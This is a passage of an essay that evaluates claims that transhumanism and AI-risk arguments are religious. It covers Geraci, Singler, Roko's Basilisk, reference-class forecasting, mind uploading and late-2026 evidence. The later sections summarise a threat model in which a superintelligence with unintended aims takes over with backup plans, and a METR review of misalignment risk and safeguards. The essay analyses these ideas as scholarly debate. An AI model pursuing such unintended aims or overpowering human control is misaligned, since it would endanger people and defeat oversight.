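The Joint Economic Committee of Congress published *Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner than You Think* in 2007. The report cites Kurzweil, discusses the Singularity and calls nanotechnology's likely effects on society difficult to overestimate. This shows that people working for Congress had read Kurzweil and took him seriously. But the committee only studies the economy and can't pass bills or spend money. Geraci's article doesn't cite a later budget or law whose drafters relied on the report, which he would need to show that it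 changed anything. His European examples are weaker still. A 2007 document for the British government described intelligent machines as possible but unlikely, and some scientists dismissed even that as uninformed.

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a professional body for electrical engineers, with a circulation above 385,000, ran a special report on the Singularity. Most contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all thought this was centuries away at the earliest. Only two essays, by the economist Robin Hanson and by Vinge, supported the idea. Geraci counts the issue as proof that scientists and engineers take the movement seriously. He has a point, since engineers don't publish special reports on ideas they consider unworthy of attention, but most of the contributors were arguing against the Singularity.

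People put money and time into the idea of the singularity through Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started at a NASA research park in California with funding from Google and others. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate program, which lasted nine weeks, and executives could take a ten-day version. Kurzweil's books served as textbooks, but the curriculum also included finance, energy and law, and Diamandis promised executives a "forward looking radar" for the next five to ten years of business. People could therefore apply for the business forecasting or for contacts in Silicon Valley without expecting to live forever.

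In August 2011, Geraci wrote on his blog that it was still unclear whether Singularity University would do more than create business opportunities and provide Kurzweil with a check. The school became a for-profit company in 2013, Google had ended its grants by 2018, and the company came to focus on courses and events for executives.

### Calling transhumanism a religion

Chidester defines religion as negotiating what it means to be human. Because this definition isn't modeled on belief in God, it is useful for studying popular culture. In *Authentic Fakes* (2005), he applies it to baseball, Coca-Cola and rock and roll. He considers such fakes authentic because they still give people transcendence, purpose and a community.

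Geraci looked for these benefits in Second Life. In discussing it, he uses "collective effervescence", the sociologist Émile Durkheim's term for the excitement people feel when they gather for a ritual, according to Augsburg University's *Ch. 3 Study Questions*. Prisco gives an example from a 2008 scientific conference held inside World of Warcraft. At the end he found himself shouting "FOR SCIENCE, AND FOR THE HORDE!" (the Horde is one of the game's two warring sides), which he says isn't his usual behavior.

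Chidester's definition is too broad. Campaigners for animal rights, judges in abortion cases and hospital committees on gene editing all negotiate the boundaries of the human, but few people would call their work religion. Durkheim's definition is narrower because it requires beliefs and practices about sacred things, which people set apart and forbid, and a moral community that shares them. The Order of Cosmic Engineers tried to become something like such a community, but reading Kurzweil at home and agreeing with him does not make someone part of one.

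Geraci and Robinson apply an even weaker test for religion when they write that engineers who promise a future of immortal uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work". If making that promise is enough, the interviews and surveys were unnecessary. Geraci admitted to AI and Faith that, as a scholar of religion, he may be "inclined to see it wherever I go", though he doesn't think he is far wrong about Apocalyptic AI.

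Transhumanists disagree about the label. Prisco accepts it, and in his 2010 review he expected some of them to drop him on Facebook for saying so. When he reissued an essay on the religious side of transhumanism in 2011, others objected. Geraci made fun of them on his blog for denying that beliefs "about stuff that hasn't happened yet" could be religious. This misses their best argument, which is that many forecasts can't be checked for decades, such as those about the climate in 2100, and aren't religious. It matters more whether believers would give up the forecast if the evidence contradicted it, and Geraci reports no survey question about that.

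In a later book, which Prisco quotes, Geraci traces the disagreement to two British biologists, J. B. S. Haldane, who rejected religion, and Julian Huxley, who thought transhumanism was religious. He says that most transhumanists today follow Haldane but that Huxley's is "the clearer vision". So by his own account, most transhumanists reject his description of them. He could still be right, because people can misdescribe what they are doing, but he needs more than a broad definition to show that they are doing so here.

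First Things' *Transhumanism is Religion for Atheists* reports a poll in which about 60 percent of the transhumanist institute's readers were atheists and 11 percent agnostics. The article treats this as support for calling transhumanism a substitute faith, but a transhumanist could equally cite it to show that the movement has no religion. Cannon combines transhumanism with Mormonism, so he doesn't need transhumanism to be a religion.

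One group explicitly called itself religious. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. In its legal filings, the church gave its purpose as the realization and worship of a "Godhead" based on artificial intelligence. Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020, donated its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, and announced a revival in 2023. Way of the Future would meet even a definition of religion that requires a god and worship, but it showed few signs of communal life. Members of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which had no god, did meet, argue and hold a ceremony.

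### Reviews of the book

The bookseller Schweitzer Online reprints two favorable comments on *Apocalyptic AI*. A writer in the *Journal of Religion and Popular Culture* expected scholars of popular science and religion to find the book helpful and recommended parts of it for undergraduate classes. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, called it thoughtful but placed the apocalyptic scenarios "for now in the realm of science fiction". Publishers choose such lines to sell books, and neither comment addresses the quality of the evidence. Ali's 2019 academic critique is about race and empire.

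In a 2012 reader review on Goodreads, John Carter McKnight discusses the fieldwork in Geraci's book and accuses Geraci of "cherry-picking his own evidence". According to McKnight, Geraci reports that senior roboticists loved science fiction when they were young and that today's students hardly read it, then declares the genre critically important to robotics. McKnight also objects that Geraci generalizes from a tiny minority in Second Life to all its residents, and from them to online gaming as a whole, even though the book quotes someone who calls World of Warcraft "the new golf". The survey figures support this objection. McKnight is less critical of the material on government, and considers the connection between transhumanism and policy "clear and well-documented". The connection is clear and well documented in citations and conferences, but much less so in spending.

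## Are arguments about AI risk religious in form?

Geraci studied writers who promise salvation through machines. People who argue that AI is dangerous warn instead of a catastrophe that they think humanity can still prevent. Some people belong to both groups, but a comparison with religion that fits Moravec may not fit the warnings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a good test because its authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, state the warning about as starkly as anyone has.

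### A worked example

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies make AI. Engineers set up a network of billions of numbers and run an automatic process that adjusts them until the outputs score well, rather than writing the system's behavior line by line. Nobody can identify the system's aims by reading the finished network, and good scores in training don't prove that it has the aims its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more offspring, and one result was a taste for sugar, which people now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly every mental task, would likewise end up with aims nobody chose. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, and very few are best achieved by keeping humans alive. In their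 view, such a machine would win a conflict with humanity, and people would get no second try. They want governments to agree that nobody may build one.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, took *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to mean that any AI smarter than humans will set out to eliminate them, and objected that existing systems have shown no malice. The blogger Zvi replies in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the argument requires only that the AI be indifferent to humans, since people also destroy many things they have nothing against. Marcus also complains that the book's takeover story depends on many unlikely events. Zvi answers that the machine in the story tries several plans at once and keeps backups, so a single failure wouldn't stop it. Marcus makes a stronger point when he says that a machine's victory is possible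 but not certain. Zvi disagrees with him about that, though he too finds the authors overconfident. Marcus accepts that nobody yet knows how to make such machines safe.

Few of Geraci's marks of apocalypticism fit this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need their readers to feel alienated from the present world, which they are trying to keep. They don't divide the world into good minds and bad bodies, and nobody in their account gets a new body. They do suggest that people with enhanced intelligence might one day solve the problem, but the case for stopping doesn't depend on that. There is no judgment, because good and bad people die alike. The remade cosmos does fit, since the machine would turn the Earth and then other star systems into whatever serves its aims. This closely resembles Moravec's wavefront of robots, except that Moravec considers it an improvement.

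Some features the book shares with the ancient texts aren't on Geraci's list. In both, the danger is total and may be near, a few people see it while most don't, and readers must act. In *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, a commentary for Religion News Service, the religion scholar Russell Johnson finds an "if" clause in both religious apocalypticism and AI warnings, because some people will be spared if they are faithful, or if engineers give AI human values. But in Revelation, repentance saves the believer and the old world still ends, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that if nobody builds the machine, the catastrophe doesn't happen to anyone. The biblical book of Jonah is closer to their view. Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, its people repent, and God spares the city. An engineer's warning to a town about a weak dam works the same way, so the resemblance to Jonah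 is not evidence of anything specifically religious.

### Vocabulary, groups and structure

Writers who see religion in arguments about AI risk often mix three kinds of evidence: the words people use, how groups behave, and the form of the arguments.

Religious vocabulary is the weakest evidence that arguments about AI risk are religious in form. Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI developers risked "summoning a demon", a vivid way of saying that AI could get out of control. Often the religious words come from the critics. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, the religion scholars J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen write that talk of alignment, the effort to make AI systems' aims match human values, involves the "mythic projection of a coming robot God". They worry that such talk draws attention away from corporate power. It may, but a danger can be real even if discussing it distracts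 people from other problems.

In a 2019 article, published in the same symposium as Ali's critique of Geraci, the anthropologist Beth Singler compared a group that showed "existential hope" with one that showed "existential despair". The hopeful group was a philosophical society whose two-day conference at a British university drew 50 to 60 people, mostly young white men. One speaker wanted technology to phase out suffering in all sentient beings. Singler told members that their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded rather like talk about God, and they strongly denied it.

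Her example of despair was LessWrong, an online forum about rationality that Yudkowsky founded. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84.2 percent of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 29.9 percent came from families without religion. Many members could therefore have absorbed religious ideas as children, though the same is true of atheists in general.

Singler focuses on a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to create it. It could punish even the dead by torturing simulated copies of them. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. LessWrong members themselves noted the idea's similarity to Pascal's wager, the argument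 that one should believe in God because the possible reward and punishment are infinite. One member said it was like what they had heard in Sunday school.

Roko's Basilisk combines resurrection with judgment, which the robotics books left out, so it is more like Revelation than anything in Kurzweil. But it is a poor guide to arguments about AI risk, because it gives people a reason to build a superintelligence quickly, while Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build one. It also didn't produce a church. The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, calls it a larger and more influential attempt to organize a community of belief than Levandowski's Way of the Future, but Roko only wrote a forum post, which frightened some people and became famous because Yudkowsky tried to suppress it.

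Some members of the effective altruism movement pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to the charities that do the most good, which Singler also describes as secular tithing. The pledge does resemble a tithe, but many of these donors give to global health charities, so the pledge is weak evidence about AI. Singler extends her argument to claims about machine consciousness in a later textbook. Lemasters (2024), in *Beth Singler Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, reports her conclusion that such discussions "owe debts to existing theologies and eschatologies". Her fieldwork is good evidence that some people respond to AI in ways familiar from religion, but it can't show whether they are right to be afraid.

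Thelot makes the most detailed case about structure, identifying six steps: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the time of troubles, and the researcher who solves alignment is the rescuer. Thelot also compares the arrival of superintelligence with Gog and Magog, the enemies whose attack comes before the messianic age in Jewish tradition.

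The problem is that Thelot takes the six steps from different people. The corrupt body and the digital paradise come from transhumanists, while the threat to survival comes largely from people who fear what transhumanists want to build. Thelot describes the cataclysm as "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". That may be true of Gog and Magog, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the cataclysm is neither inevitable nor necessary.

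The pattern fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom better. In a 2002 essay that helped found the study of existential risk, Bostrom defined existential disasters to include both extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically cuts short humanity's potential. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Grba (2025) objects that by this standard a fair and sustainable society that never made major technological progress would count as a failure alongside nuclear holocaust. Grba is scathing about the whole field, but he is right that the definition includes a hope like Kurzweil's. A reader who rejects that hope can drop the part about potential and still worry about extinction.

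In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer and physicist Adam Becker argues that Silicon Valley's leaders and the thinkers who influence them, including Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, make promises that appeal to old longings for immortality but can't deliver it. He also traces some of their ideas to unorthodox Christian thinkers. Following ideas from person to person is the right way to show that they came from religion. But this evidence applies best to ideas about space settlement and immortality, and the argument that training may give a machine the wrong aims doesn't depend on a religious source.

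Johnson quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which Becker says that people who predict doom "serve the same interests" as those who expect AI to solve everything, because both make the technology seem enormously powerful. Some executives have benefited from sounding alarmed. Yudkowsky and Soares are a strange example, though, because the ban they propose would end the business.

In *Artificial Religion* (2026), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh argues more broadly that religious patterns form a hidden "grammar" in Western thinking about machines. He attributes AI's appeal both to Western religious culture and to universal human aspirations. These explanations compete, because the more universal the aspirations are, the less Western religion is needed to explain AI's appeal. Geraci's account of Moravec has the same difficulty. A pattern that is often invisible is also hard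 to test for, though historians could check whether people from other religious backgrounds imagine AI differently.

### From form to truth

Geraci doesn't judge whether the predictions are true, but Thelot writes that the similarities make the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as signs of old anxieties. That conclusion doesn't follow from the similarities alone.

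In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, the LessWrong user taw (2010) argues that belief in the singularity should get a very low probability, because beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, form a huge reference class with a success rate of zero. A reference class is a set of similar cases, and forecasters often do better if they ask how those cases turned out and ignore the details of the one at hand. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week early but finished about three days early.

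The argument has some force. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dated predictions of apocalyptic events, all wrong so far. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next try will succeed, after *s* successes in *n* tries, as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no successes in 200 tries, that is 1/202, or about half a percent. A half-percent chance of human extinction would still deserve a government's attention. The list is also biased, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, although this bias doesn't explain the failed predictions of paradise.

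Laplace's rule assumes that the cases are alike, and most replies to taw disputed this assumption. Roko, who wrote the Basilisk post later that year, argued that cryonics looks hopeless when classed with promises of eternal life but better when classed with medical treatments that have an accepted scientific theory behind them. Another commenter compared cryonics with techniques that reverse what doctors once considered death, such as restarting a heart. Yudkowsky called the exchange "reference class tennis" and put taw's skepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which also has a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson used the earlier jumps in economic growth that came with farming and industry, and concluded that the next jump could bring an economy that doubles every week or two. So the method can give a transformed world almost no chance or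 predict a startling one, depending on which cases the forecaster picks.

Yudkowsky was right that shopping trips resemble one another far more than the singularity resembles the Second Coming, but this proves less than he wanted. Another commenter pointed out that people who ignored the alarming details were right about several supposed turning points, including the feared coal shortage of the 1890s and the food scares of the 1960s. The most useful reference class is probably earlier forecasts of human-level AI, because those forecasters also reasoned from technical progress. Their record is poor. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work within twenty years. In 2007 Ben Goertzel, who later co-founded the Order of Cosmic Engineers, thought a coordinated effort could bring the Singularity by about 2016. This record is a good reason to distrust exact dates,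 but it doesn't show that the event will never happen.

The other reply is that a belief's origin doesn't settle its truth. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the idea because it sounded like Genesis. In the 1960s, astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe, which persuaded most of these physicists. Origins matter more when a belief has little else to support it. If people expect to live forever mainly because they are afraid of dying, pointing out the fear leaves little reason to agree with them.

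The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and his coauthors (2011) asked what support believers have for the Singularity, which is a better question than whether it sounds religious. They distinguished strict rationalists, who demand a proof, from moderate rationalists, who demand at least an evident argument, and fideists, who believe on faith. They classified belief in the Singularity as fideist. Because they were judging the arguments available in 2011, new evidence can overturn their conclusion, but it can't change how closely the Singularity resembles the Book of Revelation.

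### Judging uploading on its merits

In *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot calls the hope of uploading "technological supernaturalism" and draws out its parallels with religion. She also cites psychologists who think that fear of death drives both. But she says this doesn't falsify the Singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies religion. She objects to uploading itself on separate, logical grounds.

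Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person survives wherever the pattern of the brain survives. Suppose a technician scans Anna's brain and starts two uploads, B and C. Both have Anna's pattern, so on their view both are Anna. Two things identical to a third are identical to each other, so B and C must be the same person. But they are plainly two people, who can have separate conversations and come to disagree, so the pattern view leads to a contradiction.

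A defender could say that Anna survives only if there is exactly one upload. But then whether upload B is Anna depends on whether somebody in another room has started upload C, which is hard to believe. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested giving up identity and saying that having a successor with one's memories and character is about as good as surviving. That view is consistent, but it offers less than Kurzweil promised. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, in a published response, called this sort of reasoning "analytic nitpicking" because such distinctions make no difference that a scientist could measure, but they matter to someone deciding whether to let a machine destroy their brain during a scan.

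Proudfoot's objection doesn't depend on the comparison between uploading and resurrection. It also applies only to personal survival. A machine that ran a perfect copy of Anna could exist even if it wasn't Anna, and a superintelligence could be dangerous without being any particular person.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil's forecasts have dates, so people can check them. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his earlier dates of 2029 for machines as intelligent as people and 2045 for humans merging with machines. In 2002, he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. The computer passes if judges cannot tell it from a human in two-hour typed interviews.

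With three years to go, Kurzweil's supposedly religious forecast for 2029 looks reasonable. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked mathematics, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Progress on ordinary work has also been fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reports 41.3 percent for its newest public model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Current systems still fail most of these projects, but they surpass nearly all people at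 mathematics.

The 2045 date depends on technology that connects brains and computers far more closely than anything now available, and mind uploading is further off still. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring diagram also omits much of what a working simulation would need, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes as the animal learns. Nobody has uploaded a person. The writers Geraci studied presented intelligent machines and uploading as one future, but the evidence for uploading remains thin, and the now strong evidence for intelligent machines doesn't show that uploading is possible.

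Claims about risk are harder to check. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some of the papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures these papers describe can be neither proven nor disproven, and that readers can only judge how plausible they are. That conclusion is too sweeping. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but researchers can test whether AI systems are becoming more capable, whether training gives them the aims that developers intended, and whether safeguards stop them when training fails to do so.

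Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster only once a machine is powerful enough to defeat humanity, so they can discount good behavior by weaker systems. This partly protects their prediction from being tested, as a prophet's is when he keeps moving the date. But the reasoning can be sound, since a bridge that holds up under cars may still collapse under a train.

The evaluation group METR (October 2026) reached a similar judgment about present systems in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not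 confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. The review implies that the main reason for thinking today's models safe will weaken as models become more capable, but it doesn't support the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence.
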